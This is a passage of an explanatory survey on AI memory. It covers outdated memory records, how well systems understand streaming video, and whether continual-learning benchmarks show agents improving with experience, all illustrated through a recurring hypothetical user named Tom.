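All the errors described so far leave a system without the right information. An outdated memory can do more damage, because the system easily finds it and acts on it. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a simulated agent that repeatedly chooses a tool for a task. A hidden rule determines which tool works. Each run has four phases of 40 tasks. The rule stays stable in the first phase, drifts slightly in the second, reverses completely in the third and returns to its original form in the fourth. After each task, the agent learns whether it succeeded and updates its memory.

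During the full reversal, an agent with append-only memory, which keeps every record in use, succeeded 21.0% of the time, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no memory. The agent without memory fell back on a mediocre default choice that was sometimes right, while the agent with memory kept finding and following records of the tool that used to work. Similarly, an assistant with no notes about Tom would have to ask whether he still has his office job, but one with only the old note might renew his parking permit without asking.

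Replacing old records with new ones did not solve the problem. An agent that kept only the latest record for each kind of task also scored 21.0%. This was because it saved only successes, and it seldom had a new success to save as long as it kept choosing the old tool.

The researchers' own system, TEPA, learns from failures too. It estimates the reliability of each record from its successes, s, and failures, f:

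reliability = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA stops using a record when its estimated success rate falls below 0.3, once there are at least five results. But a tool with ten successes would have to fail 25 times before that happened. A second rule therefore drops a record when its recent success rate falls below 34%. With both rules, the agent succeeded 95.0% of the time during the reversal, failing about two of the 40 tasks while it adapted. TEPA archives dropped records and can restore them if they become correct again.

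This experiment used a fixed program that always acts on what is in its memory. A language model might detect that a record was old or that a tool had just failed, so the 21% figure is not an estimate for a real assistant. A separate test used a language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, with lists in which later facts replaced some earlier ones. It answered 58.3% of the questions correctly when the memory kept every fact in use, and 89.0% when TEPA removed the outdated ones. Keeping only the latest version of each fact worked just as well.

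But removing old facts does not always help. On a much longer list, TEPA answered none of the questions correctly, while the memory that kept everything answered 35% correctly. In a simulation of changing user preferences, the best version of TEPA did no better overall than having no memory.

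## How well do systems understand video as it arrives?

In most of the tests so far, somebody had already put the events into words. A camera supplies only pictures, so a system has to notice an event before it can remember it. Suppose Tom spends the day wearing glasses with a camera and an AI assistant. At 8 a.m. he comes home and puts his keys on the washing machine, which takes two seconds. At 6 p.m. he asks, "Where did I leave my keys?"

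The assistant may fail because it never saw the keys clearly, or because it saw them but kept no usable record. If Tom had asked it to warn him whenever he left without his keys, it could also fail by speaking too late or not at all.

### How a stream differs from a recording

A system that answers questions about a recorded clip usually gets the whole clip along with the question. It knows from the start that it is looking for keys, and it can watch any scene again. In a stream, the system has only the frames up to the present, and it loses the earlier ones unless it saves them. A question can come at any moment, and the video continues while the system works on the answer. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EOV-Bench*, describe the task with two equations:

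Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, Xₜ)

answer = F(Q, Cₜ, Mₜ)

Here X is the video that has just arrived, and U uses it to update the memory, M. When a question Q arrives, F computes the answer from M and from C, the latest frames that are not yet in memory. This is difficult because U runs before Q exists, so at 8 in the morning the system has to decide what to keep without knowing that anyone will ask about keys.

A streaming system may also have to choose when to speak. If Tom asks it to warn him about his keys, it should stay silent for hours and then speak within a few seconds of his opening the front door.

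Tests do not always impose all of these conditions. *StreamArena* (2026), a benchmark of long streams, notes that several streaming systems come with evaluation software that reconstructs a stretch of past video when a question arrives. The software keeps no hidden record of the video between tasks.

### How much video fits in a context window

Earlier Gemini models used 258 tokens per frame of video, according to Google's documentation. At one frame per second, an hour of video takes 3,600 × 258 = 928,800 tokens, which almost fills a million-token context window. A 16-hour day takes about 14.9 million tokens. Hassabis's estimate that a million-token window holds about 20 minutes of video implies roughly three frames per second, at 258 tokens each.

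The simplest way to save tokens is to look less often. The table shows what this does to Tom's chances.

| One frame every | Tokens per hour | Tokens per 16-hour day | Chance that a frame catches a two-second event |
|---|---|---|---|
| second | 928,800 | 14.9 million | 100% |
| 10 seconds | 92,880 | 1.5 million | 20% |
| minute | 15,480 | 248,000 | 3% |

If Tom stays in the room, later frames may still show the keys on the machine. But when 258 tokens each cover an equal share of a picture, that share is about 0.4%, and keys on the far side of a room may take up less.

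*FastBench* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of sampling rate with 306 questions about fast events, such as how many times a kingfisher flaps its wings. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 32.9% at 2 frames per second and 44.6% at 24. At 30, its score fell to 42.1% overall, and from 46.2% to 37.5% on questions about earlier events. Every run had a budget equivalent to 120 full-HD frames, which covers a minute of video at 2 frames per second but only four seconds at 30, so sampling faster captures more detail but leaves the model with less of the past. The researchers had discarded questions that a model could answer at 2 frames per second, so the loss from sampling at that rate would be smaller for ordinary video.

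The best model in the study, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored only 50.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.7%. In one clip, someone removes a wooden board from between two metal rods, which then touch and produce sparks. Neither Gemini nor ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Realtime mentioned the board. Both attributed the sparks to a short circuit in a capacitor, an explanation anyone could have given after seeing only the sparks.

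A system could save tokens by using a high frame rate only when something is happening. When Hu and colleagues let Gemini request a higher frame rate, its score rose to 52.2%. The score reached 57.5% when people had marked the important moments in advance, so the model often failed to request a higher frame rate when one would have helped.

### How systems keep the past

A sliding window keeps only the most recent frames, so the amount of video a model processes at once stays the same however long the video runs. According to *Memory as Weights* (2026), which proposes storing a video's history in a model's weights, the streaming models AURA and VideoChat3 work from the last 30 and 16 seconds, respectively. Within half a minute of Tom leaving the room, neither model would still have the frames that showed his keys.

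Because consecutive frames are often similar, other systems compare the tokens of each new frame with those already stored, then drop or merge the near-duplicates. If Tom reads in a chair for an hour, this saves a lot of space and loses very little. But the keys change only a token or two in the picture of the washing machine, so a system with a loose similarity threshold may treat the frame with the keys as a repeat of the one without them.

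*Revisiting Compact Streaming Video Memory* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes StreamLoG, a system designed to avoid this by storing what each frame adds. StreamLoG sorts a frame's tokens into groups and stores the centre of each group, plus a few numbers that describe how its members differ from the centre. When a group closely resembles one from an earlier frame, the system reuses the earlier group's statistics. It can still retrieve every frame separately, and each frame takes up about a sixteenth of the usual memory.

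Once a fixed-size memory bank is full, the system has to merge or overwrite something to store new frames. *A Simple Baseline for Streaming Video Understanding* (Shen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions. Flash-VStream reserves some slots for overall summaries and others for detailed frames. StreamForest arranges events in a tree and decides which to merge by their distance in time, their similarity and how often it has merged them before. At one frame per second, a bank with 1,000 slots would have to fit about 58 frames into each slot by the end of a 16-hour day, so two frames of Tom's keys would have little influence on what it stores.

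Like EM-LLM, ReKV stores the model's keys and values outside the context and searches them later. It also stores the average key of each frame. When Tom asks his question, ReKV compares the question with these averages and loads the best-matching frames back into the model. It doesn't have to discard the morning, but the stored data keeps growing. Llama 3 70B needs 328 kilobytes per token, so a 16-hour day would take 4.9 terabytes. A small object may also leave little trace in the average for a whole frame.

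Finally, a system can keep a written log of the video. In Dai and colleagues' AsyncMemFlow, one model receives 30 frames from each minute of video and writes timestamped descriptions of the objects, their appearance and their relationships. A second step groups the descriptions into scenes and the scenes into events to produce a Memory Map. The system reads the whole map to answer a question about the past, but uses only the last five frames for a question about the present. Preparing the map takes about 20 seconds per minute of video, but this runs in the background, and an answer takes 1.3 seconds on average.

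Some logs also follow individual people or objects. The system in *Bridging Modalities, Spanning Time* (2026) can give its answering model the key facts about one of them, collected from the entire video. An entry for "Tom's keys" would be ideal for his question, but if the describer writes only "Tom comes in and sits down", no later search of the log will find the keys. Training can improve what the describer writes. *MemLife* (2026) reports that training the model that writes the memories raised accuracy on four benchmarks, although the training examples came from only one of them.

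### Learning when to stay silent

An ordinary language model replies to every message, but a streaming model receives a new frame every second or so and should usually stay silent. VideoLLM-online (2024) was an early model trained to do this. *StreamFlow* (2026) describes VideoLLM-online's method as combining a training objective for streams, a way of turning recorded videos into dialogues, and a format that interleaves frames with replies.

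Suppose a recorded video has a label saying that a man goes out without his keys at 9:14:07. Developers can turn it into a dialogue in which the man asks for a warning at the start and the reply comes straight after the frame for 9:14:07. After every other frame, the correct output is a special token that means silence. The model's error at each frame is then:

if there is nothing to say: −log P(silence)

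if there is something to say: −log P(correct reply)

Training reduces a model's total error across all frames, but one difficulty is that silence is nearly always correct. In an hour of video sampled at one frame per second, with two replies, a model that never spoke would be right after 99.9% of the frames. Developers can counter this by giving the replies more weight in training, or by letting the model speak whenever the probability it assigns to silence falls below a set level.

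Later systems divide the work or are trained differently. Dispider has separate parts for perceiving, deciding whether to respond and responding. MMDuet2 learned from rewards over whole conversations. Models without special training can also wait to respond if they are prompted to output a word such as "Silent" until they are ready, an approach Hu and colleagues used in their tests.

### What the last four frames can answer

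StreamingBench and OVO-Bench are two widely used tests of streaming video. Shen and colleagues tested an ordinary model on 2,500 StreamingBench questions about the present, and on OVO-Bench questions about both the present and the past. The model saw only the last four frames, sampled one second apart, and had no other memory. The table compares this model with HERMES, a system that has a compressed memory and is built on the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-VL.

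| Questions | People | Last four frames | HERMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingBench, present | 91.5% | 78.5% | 79.4% |
| OVO-Bench, present | 93.2% | 78.4% | 69.0% |
| OVO-Bench, past | 92.3% | 51.9% | 49.4% |

A model given four frames scored higher than HERMES on OVO-Bench, even on questions about the past, and almost as high on StreamingBench. The newer Qwen3-VL, also given four frames, beat HERMES on StreamingBench too. A high score on either test is therefore weak evidence that a system remembers anything.

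Four seconds of video are enough for half of the questions about the past, partly because guessing helps on multiple-choice questions. The evidence may also still be on screen for some questions. Shen and colleagues further object that one of the three groups of questions about the past tests whether a model resists a misleading question, which does not require remembering an earlier event.

Systems' remaining weakness in understanding the present varies by task. Qwen3-VL read text as well as people did, at 94.0%, but scored 65.7% on spatial understanding, compared with 92.7% for people. Adding memories can make perception worse. Giving a model five retrieved passages of past video along with the recent frames raised its score by 7.1 percentage points on OVO-Bench's episodic memory questions but lowered it by 9.2 points on recognising objects in the current scene.

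Kim and colleagues built a test that requires both abilities at once. Suppose Tom moves his keys from the washing machine to his desk at noon. A minute later, the system gets two questions, asking where the keys are now and where they were near the beginning. It earns credit only if it answers both correctly. The researchers made 440 question pairs like this from existing benchmarks and tested several systems built on LLaVA-OneVision, a 7-billion-parameter model.

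Without any video, the model got 7.0% of the pairs right, about the same as guessing. With only recent frames, it got 4.8%, because it tended to give the current answer to both questions. ReKV, which searches earlier video for every question, got 14.8%. It correctly answered 48.4% of the questions about the earlier state but only 33.2% of those about the current one, so old evidence seems to have interfered with its answers about the present.

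StreamLoG did best, at 22.0%. It first checks how much the recent frames change the model's internal representation of the question. If they change it very little, the answer is probably not in those frames, so the system searches its memory. On another base model, StreamLoG's advantage over ReKV was much smaller, 17.7% against 15.9%, so it is uncertain how widely the method helps.

### The same question half an hour later

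Dai and colleagues tried to separate forgetting from other kinds of failure. They wrote 4,337 questions about 54 hours of video. They repeated the questions about the past at delays of 30 seconds to 32 minutes, running the system afresh for each delay, and excluded questions that later footage would help to answer. Systems had to answer in at most five words, with no options to choose from, so guessing was of little use.

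The table shows scores out of 100 for five systems that all used Qwen3-VL 8B to answer. The scores for the longest delay cover fewer questions because some videos were too short.

| System | What it keeps | Present | Past, 30 seconds | Past, 8 minutes | Past, 32 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent frames only | A short window | 75.4 | 8.5 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Flash-VStream | A fixed-size bank | 54.2 | 16.5 | 13.2 | 12.9 |
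| HERMES | A compressed cache | 66.5 | 42.2 | 27.0 | 22.2 |
| OASIS | A hierarchy of events | 71.3 | 33.0 | 26.1 | 23.7 |
| AsyncMemFlow | A written log | 75.2 | 49.9 | 41.0 | 41.6 |

The model that scored 75.4 on questions about the present did very poorly when asked about the same material half a minute later, a weakness that OVO-Bench's multiple-choice questions had largely hidden. The written log helped most, but even with it the system failed about half of the questions after only 30 seconds, probably in large part because the log never contained the necessary detail. When a stronger model wrote the descriptions, the score at 30 seconds rose to 55.7, and it was still 51.6 after 32 minutes.

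A system can also keep a description and still fail to use it. When the researchers gave the answering model all the original descriptions without organising them into a map, its score fell from 44.5 at 30 seconds to 26.3 at eight minutes, although nothing had been deleted. Similarly, OASIS's average score on questions about the past rose from 28.9 to 36.7 when the answering model read all the stored descriptions directly instead of relying on the usual search.

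StreamArena covers longer gaps, with 877 questions about past events in 237 videos. AsyncMemFlow scored 36.6% when the event was less than five minutes old and 18.9% when it was more than half an hour old. StreamMind, which is built on a far larger model, scored 17.1% at the longest gap. *Beyond Answering* (2026) reports that AURA 2.0, a newer version of AURA, scored 28.5% on questions about the present, 24.5% on all questions about the past, and 17.0% at the longest gap.

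These scores fall more steeply than those Dai and colleagues report, but the two tests do not measure quite the same thing. StreamArena uses different questions at each gap, and those about older events may be harder. The gaps in both tests are much shorter than the ten hours between Tom's morning and his question.

### A week of someone's life

Research on questions like Tom's began with recorded video. Ego4D, a collection of about 3,000 hours of first-person video released in 2022, included tasks called episodic memory. A system received a video and a question, such as where the wearer had put an object, and had to find the part of the video that contained the answer. The system knew the question before it searched, so these tasks tested finding an event more than deciding what to remember.

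EgoLifeQA extended the idea to a week of recordings from people wearing camera glasses. Its questions are multiple choice, and it does not stop systems from searching the whole recording. At one frame per second for 16 hours a day, a week of video comes to 104 million tokens. *Beyond the Timeline* (2026) compares many systems on this test. EgoButler, which is built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 36.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 46.8% with 3,000 frames and accompanying text, GPT-5 scored 48.6%, and WorldMM, a memory system that uses GPT-5, scored 65.6%. *VMSA* (November 2026) reported 66.8% for an agent that searches stored memories of the video.

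A model can answer some of the questions on this test without pictures. GPT-4.1 scored 36.0% from text alone, about the same as EgoButler, which also worked from text. WorldMM's advantage over GPT-5 alone suggests that good organisation and search matter a great deal for video of this length.

*EgoMemReason* (2026) introduced harder questions about the same week. Each question is asked at a set time, and the system may use only what happened before then. On average, a question requires evidence from 5.1 separate stretches of video, such as each time Tom put his keys down. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest in the original study, at 39.6%. The agent in *VMSA* scored 38.6%, compared with 37.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 27.8% for GPT-5.

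The causes of models' errors in *EgoMemReason* varied by question type. Models failed questions about objects mostly because they did not recognise fine visual details, a problem that a larger memory store would do little to fix. On questions about events, they lost track of how things fitted together over long periods. On questions about habits, they failed to draw a general pattern from a few scattered examples.

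A benchmark that spans four months can be less demanding than one that records a week almost continuously, because it can contain less video per person. *EgoMonth* (2026) has 1,443 questions about recordings of 20 people over periods of 20 to 120 days. The recordings total just over 300 hours, or about 15 hours per person, which is less than a single 16-hour day. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71.8% and people scored 94.2%.

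### Speaking at the right moment

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SVUBench*, tested whether models speak when they should. Their benchmark has 12,131 questions and almost 63,000 moments at which a model ought to respond. For each event there is a window of time in which a response is useful, and the credit for a correct response shrinks within it:

credit = 10^(−delay / τ)

The delay runs from the start of the window, and τ depends mainly on how long the event lasts. If Tom takes four seconds to open the door and leave, τ is 4. A warning after two seconds earns 32% of the credit, and one after four seconds earns 10%. The overall score also penalises unnecessary speech:

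score = 100 × 2 × total credit / (number of events + number of responses)

An assistant that gave Tom one perfect warning and nine needless ones would score only 18.

The best of 17 models, MOSS-VL-Realtime, scored 14.6. The score is low partly because the scoring is strict, but streaming models trained on when to speak also missed 64% to 84% of the windows entirely. MOSS-VL-Realtime scored 19.6 on videos of five to ten minutes and 7.3 on videos over half an hour.

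Scoring content and timing separately shows what went wrong. DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash, a general model, understood far more of the video than MOSS-VL-Realtime, scoring 63.0 for content against 22.3. But it responded at the wrong moments, scoring 13.0 for timing against 24.2. Removing the penalty for delay raised MOSS-VL-Realtime's timing score only to 30.5, so it lost more points by missing events and responding unnecessarily than by responding slightly late.

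In a second version of the test, the request arrives partway through the video, and the first response must also list the relevant events so far, with their times. MOSS-VL-Realtime again did best but scored only 9.2. Models got the list of past events wrong in 88% to 94% of cases, often after giving a correct answer about the present.

*StreamDR* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) gave models tools to search the web while they watched video. In one example, a museum visitor asks to be told the year each artefact was found whenever one fills the view. GPT-6 Luna, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, got 44.6% of the answers right, while none of five models designed for streaming exceeded 11.0%. The streaming models rarely used the search tools, which explains much of the difference.

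GPT-6 Luna's score also doesn't account for its response time, although the researchers required the models on their own computers to keep up with the video. It averaged about 75 false alarms per request, in videos that averaged ten minutes, and the main score does not penalize these. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash scored nearly as well, 43.0%, with 11 false alarms.

These questions require the video. When Chen and colleagues replaced every frame with a black one, a smaller Qwen model's score fell from 30.6% to 2.9%, and almost all of the remaining score came from questions where the correct response was that no answer could be found. Premature responses rarely showed good foresight, since only 28% of them had the right content.

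Part of the problem is that a model cannot easily process new video while it is answering. Chen and colleagues therefore divided the work between an observer, which decides every second whether to stay silent, reply or start an investigation, and a background research agent. This raised Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash's score from 43.0% to 50.3%.

### How far Legg's remark still holds

Benchmarks now measure how well systems understand streaming video, the second gap Legg described to Patel in 2023. Liang and colleagues compare their test with eight earlier streaming benchmarks, and more have appeared since. But many of these tests still give so much weight to perceiving the current scene that a model with no memory can do well on them.

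The ability has improved unevenly. Given four recent frames, a Qwen3-VL model with 30 billion parameters scored 85.6% on OVO-Bench's questions about the present, compared with 93.2% for people. On questions about the past, the best Qwen3-VL result was 66.9%, compared with 92.3% for people. The gap between present and past scores is much wider when the questions have no answer options. Most of these tests used open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and none of the results above come from the strongest models of December 2026, which would probably do better.

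The public has been able to share live camera video with ChatGPT since December 2024 and with Gemini since 2025. In a May 2024 demonstration of Project Astra, a Google DeepMind prototype, the assistant told a user where it had seen her glasses. This is almost Tom's question, but the assistant had seen the glasses only minutes earlier. In December 2024, Google said the prototype had up to ten minutes of memory within a session.

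A million-token window holds barely an hour of video. So to answer Tom at 6 p.m., an assistant would need to have saved something about his keys shortly after 8 a.m., when they were one of thousands of small things in view.

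## Do systems that remember also improve with experience?

Suppose staff at Tom's new hospital swap shifts by filling in a form, and Tom leaves this to his assistant. The hospital rejects the first four requests because they lack the ward's code. When Tom asks what happened, the assistant correctly lists all four dates and reasons, but then it sends a fifth request without the code. This assistant would do well on a test of recall like LongMemEval. To get a swap approved, though, it also has to notice what the rejections have in common and apply that to a new request.

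Better results would not prove that the assistant had learned, either. If the hospital approves two of the first ten requests and six of the next ten, the later swaps may have been easier to arrange. The company may have updated the underlying model, or Tom may have started giving clearer instructions. To find out whether the assistant had learned, somebody would have to give the later ten requests to a copy with no memory of the earlier ones. If the copy also gets six approved, the assistant learned nothing useful from the earlier requests.

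### Problems with a hidden structure in common

Asawa and colleagues built Continual Learning Bench, published in June 2026, around this comparison. It has 301 problems in six fields. The problems within a field share a structure that nobody explains to the system and that it could not have learned in training.

| Task | Problems | What a system can discover |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in two code libraries | 19 | Where the main code is and how to test it |
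| Mapping radio channels | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including those now silent |
| Estimating patients' survival | 20 | Causes that several studies record under different names |
| Answering questions from a database | 40 | What the tables and columns mean |
| Playing poker | 120 | The fixed habits of each opponent |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates for groups of products and places |

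Two or three experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that a system with a memory should get better at them. Asawa and colleagues say that stringing together problems from existing benchmarks would not produce such a test. The designers of those benchmarks made the problems as independent as possible, so a system learns little from one that helps with the next.

The database holds product reviews from Amazon, with the column names shortened to codes such as "vrf" for a verified purchase. It stores the prices of electronics in cents and those of other products in dollars. For each question the system may run up to 15 exploratory queries. A wrong answer scores 0, and a right one scores:

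score = 1 − queries used / 15

A system that already knows the codes can count the verified purchases of electronics with one query and score 0.93, while one that has to work them out again needs two or three queries and scores 0.87 or 0.80.

After question 20, the researchers change the database. They add a column with new prices for electronics but keep the old column, so an old query still runs but returns an outdated price. They also rename one table and move some of the date information into new columns. A system that relies on its notes can then do worse than one without notes.

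### Calculating the gain

To isolate the effect of experience, Asawa and colleagues run each system twice on the same problems, once with its history and once starting afresh every time. The normalised gain is:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum − score without)

If a system scores 0.55 with experience and 0.40 without, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25. Experience gave it a quarter of the improvement that was still possible. A stronger system that rose from 0.90 to 0.925 would have the same gain. A negative gain means experience made the system worse.

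On the database task, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.205 without experience and 0.551 with it, a gain of 43.6%. Systems without experience often scored zero on a question, and much of the benefit on this task came from avoiding these complete failures.

A system can also have a high gain because it started with low scores. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad averaged a gain of 18.2% across the six tasks, but its scores covered only 3.5% of the distance from GPT-5.4's scores without experience to the maximum. Asawa and colleagues therefore report both figures. The second is more useful to a reader who wants a good system rather than a good learner.

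### Full history or a memory system?

The table shows the average gain for three models with each method of storing experience. The ACE system keeps a written playbook and revises it after each problem.

| Model | Full history in context | Notepad | Mem0 | ACE | Programming tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | not tested | not tested | 23.9% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | 20.2% | 8.6% | 14.6% (Codex) |
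| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Sonnet 4.6 had the highest gain, 25.4%, with its whole history in the context window, and Asawa and colleagues conclude that this simple method beats dedicated memory systems. The method clearly beat ACE, which also cost more than three times as much to run with the same model. The evidence that it beats Mem0 is much weaker. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 and the full history had practically the same gain, with margins of error of 6 and 9 points. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad came out slightly ahead.

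The public leaderboard that Asawa and colleagues run with the company Snorkel AI gives slightly different figures. Sonnet 4.6 with its full history ties with Claude Code at 24.1%, and with GPT-5.4, Mem0 scores 22.4% against 18.9% for the full history. In late November 2026 the leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems, all with models from the spring or earlier, so it doesn't cover Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) tests a newer method on the same six tasks but notes that its scores are not strictly comparable because it changed the procedure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes scores for a benchmark called CL-bench, but this is a different test, by Tencent and Fudan University, that measures whether a model can use new rules and facts already in its context.

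The full history probably did well in part because the tasks are short. A few dozen problems mostly fit in a large context window, so the system does not have to select what to keep. It would have to do so over several years of work, and Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that their sequences are shorter than real deployments. They also tested no method that changes a model's weights.

Remembering past experience can make a system perform worse. In the poker task, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (a big blind is the larger of the game's two compulsory bets) over 120 hands when it treated each hand as the first, but only 115 with a notepad. It may have won less because the opponent changes four times during the task, and notes about a player who calls every bet are bad advice against one who bets aggressively.

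Poker winnings also depend on luck, and Asawa and colleagues ran each system without experience only once per task. One unusually good or bad run without experience shifts the measured gain, and their margins of error do not account for this. A later paper, *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026), reduces this problem by averaging five runs without memory to get its baseline.

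*MemDev-Bench* (2026), which tests programming agents on the histories of real software projects, reports separate results for 68 tasks that an agent without memory had failed three times in a row. On these tasks, the share of broken tests that the agents repaired rose from 18.1% without memory to between 23.2% and 28.6% with it, depending on the memory system and what was stored in it. The true effect may be a little smaller, because some of these tasks would probably have gone better on a fourth attempt even without memory.

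### Adapting to new tasks without losing old gains

A system that adapts quickly to new problems risks losing what helped with earlier ones. Keeping experience in notes avoids catastrophic forgetting in the weights, but Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, argue that the conflict returns when the system searches the notes. Only some of the notes fit in the context window, so old and new experiences compete for space. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) adds that saving new records freely helps a system adapt fast but soon fills its store with duplicates and contradictions.

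Asawa and colleagues split each system's gain into what it carried over from earlier experience and what it got from adapting to a change in the task. They measure carryover on the first problem after a change, such as a new poker opponent sitting down, because the system has had no feedback on the new situation yet. They use the problems after that to measure how fast it adapts. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried over the most. Claude Code and the systems with the full history got more of their gain from adapting, and GPT-5.4 with its full history carried over almost nothing.

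One of the agents that forecast furniture sales changed its forecasts too readily. After feedback on one year's forecasts, it concluded that it had overestimated sales of a bed frame in New York, and predicted about 228 a year for the next five years. Its overall score then barely changed, from 0.945 to 0.936, but it concluded that it had underestimated the same product, and predicted a rise from 321 to 580. A forecaster who gave proper weight to all the earlier years would hardly have changed the forecast.

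An agent on the survival task had the opposite problem. It had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, but the current study did not record the traits that defined 28 of them. Earlier studies that the agent had seen did record those traits, but it decided that the 28 groups belonged to some other study and gave them all the same estimate. A recall test would probably have missed this problem, because the relevant information was in the agent's history.

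*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) varies how useful earlier experience is by giving agents two kinds of task sequence in programming, research and language reasoning. In a "compositional" sequence, the solution to an early task is deliberately part of a later one. For Tom's assistant, such a sequence might start with finding the ward codes, then move to filling in one form, and end with a three-way swap that requires both. In a "naive" sequence, there is no guarantee that earlier tasks will help with later ones.

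The naive sequences hardly distinguished good memory designs from bad ones. The compositional sequences distinguished them more clearly, but mainly by how well each design picked up new material. On naive sequences and held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse. A designer who tested only on compositional sequences could therefore choose a memory that picks up new material well but hurts performance when the next task is unrelated. Shu and colleagues' method, MemProbe, filters out unreliable experiences before storing past interactions, insights and skills.

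Another remedy is to store lessons from different kinds of tasks separately. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested an agent on 12 rounds of code repair with several recurring families of tasks. When all the families shared one memory, the agent averaged 0.008 below an agent that never updated its memory. With a separate memory for each family, it averaged 0.055 above that agent. The improvement is small, and it depends on knowing which family a new task belongs to.

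*Harness Continual Learning* (2026) compares two versions of one system on a sequence of text tasks. The version that favoured adapting finished with an average of 76.1% and forgot 0.40% on average, while the version that favoured keeping old abilities finished with 70.7% and forgot 0.27%. On tasks with images, however, the second version had a higher average and also forgot less, so the effect of favouring old abilities depends on the type of task.

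### Earlier examples, hints and second attempts

Several newer benchmarks also compare systems with and without earlier experience. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) has agents do 100 related tasks in each of five domains, either independently or in order with a growing library of skills. Working in order generally raised scores, but the gains varied widely between models and domains.

*AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses mystery stories. An agent can ask 20 questions to find the hidden explanation of a strange event, and its answer earns up to 100 points. The agent either starts without practice or first works through six other stories and sees their solutions. Those solutions don't explain the seventh story, but they could teach the agent to ask better questions, such as checking early whether an important object is really what it seems.

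Qwen 3.6 Plus rose from 24.5 points to 37.1. It was the only one of five models whose improvement was clearly more than chance, and one model's average fell. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score after the six stories, 44.4 points, but had gained only 2.8. Ranking the models by final score would therefore put Gemini first, even though Qwen improved more. These results come from only seven stories, each in four languages.

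In another part of the benchmark, Cheng and colleagues teach an agent a computation and then ask it to apply that computation to new inputs. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of the new problems after a lesson with an explanation and working code, but 6% when it had seen only the earlier question and its answer. Much of what looks like learning from experience can therefore depend on someone else writing the lesson. Tom's assistant would face the harder version, because the hospital tells it only that a request has failed and why, without supplying a procedure.

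*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is the largest of these tests, with 120 tasks based on professional jobs. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. Knowledge from earlier levels should help in later ones. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks. When agents that failed a level received feedback and could try once more, the share of levels passed by the typical system rose by 5.3 percentage points.

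That increase is not evidence that agents improve with accumulated experience, because a second attempt with the examiner's comments would help even an agent that forgot everything after each level. The low scores are also hard to interpret, since an agent may fail a later level because its memory is poor or because the work is too difficult.

### A board game played ten times

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* provides the clearest record of change during 2026. It describes a test in which AI systems repeatedly play a board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch chose this game because it is obscure, so models have probably not memorised it, and because it relies on cards, so poor vision is not much of a handicap. The test covers the first five days of the game's story, which take an experienced person two to four hours to play.

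A system plays ten times and is told that only the last two count. Its score is the better of those two results, out of 21 objectives it has to discover itself. It can read the rules and write notes. Because the software compacts its context several times per playthrough, notes are its main way of keeping specific lessons.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026) found very little evidence of learning. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did about as well after 30 playthroughs as at the start. Newer models scored somewhat higher than those from a year earlier, but they did so from their first games.

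The models' main mistake was taking too much "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck is empty. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue per round and so gets about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points per round and got fewer than eight rounds, while random play gets about five. The models also tried few different decks, although the best deck might score twice as much as the worst.

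Epoch also gave the models a strategy guide with advice from an experienced player, which added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. Poor notes were therefore only part of the problem, because the models also had trouble acting on good advice. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

To see how people learn the game, Epoch AI recruited 15 players in July and August, two of whom dropped out early. They played with the same rules and game engine as the AI systems, had up to ten playthroughs, and earned $30 an hour plus a bonus for high scores. The best player completed all 21 objectives. Epoch reports that since the release of GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have scored above the median player on average and have occasionally matched the best player.

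But a model could reach such a score without learning from practice. Epoch therefore also runs each model for only two playthroughs, telling it to score as high as possible immediately, and subtracts that result from the one after ten playthroughs. Both results are the better of two games, so the longer run gets no extra chances at a lucky score. If a model completes 8 objectives in the short run and 11 in the long one, its learning score is 3.

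In July these learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives after ten playthroughs than after two in one of Epoch's settings, and other frontier models gained two or three. Epoch thinks better notes are part of the reason. The direction of change is fairly convincing because several models improved, but the sizes are less certain. Epoch now runs most settings five times, and since September it has analysed its learning experiments internally instead of publishing them as charts. Runs of 18 playthroughs added little, so the models seem to do most of their learning within the first ten.

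The comparison with people is looser because researchers cannot make a person forget the game and start again. Epoch instead compares each person's last two games with their first two. The players knew that their early games did not count, which may have lowered those scores and made their learning look larger, although Epoch saw nobody waste a game.

### The banned card, compaction and an outside audit

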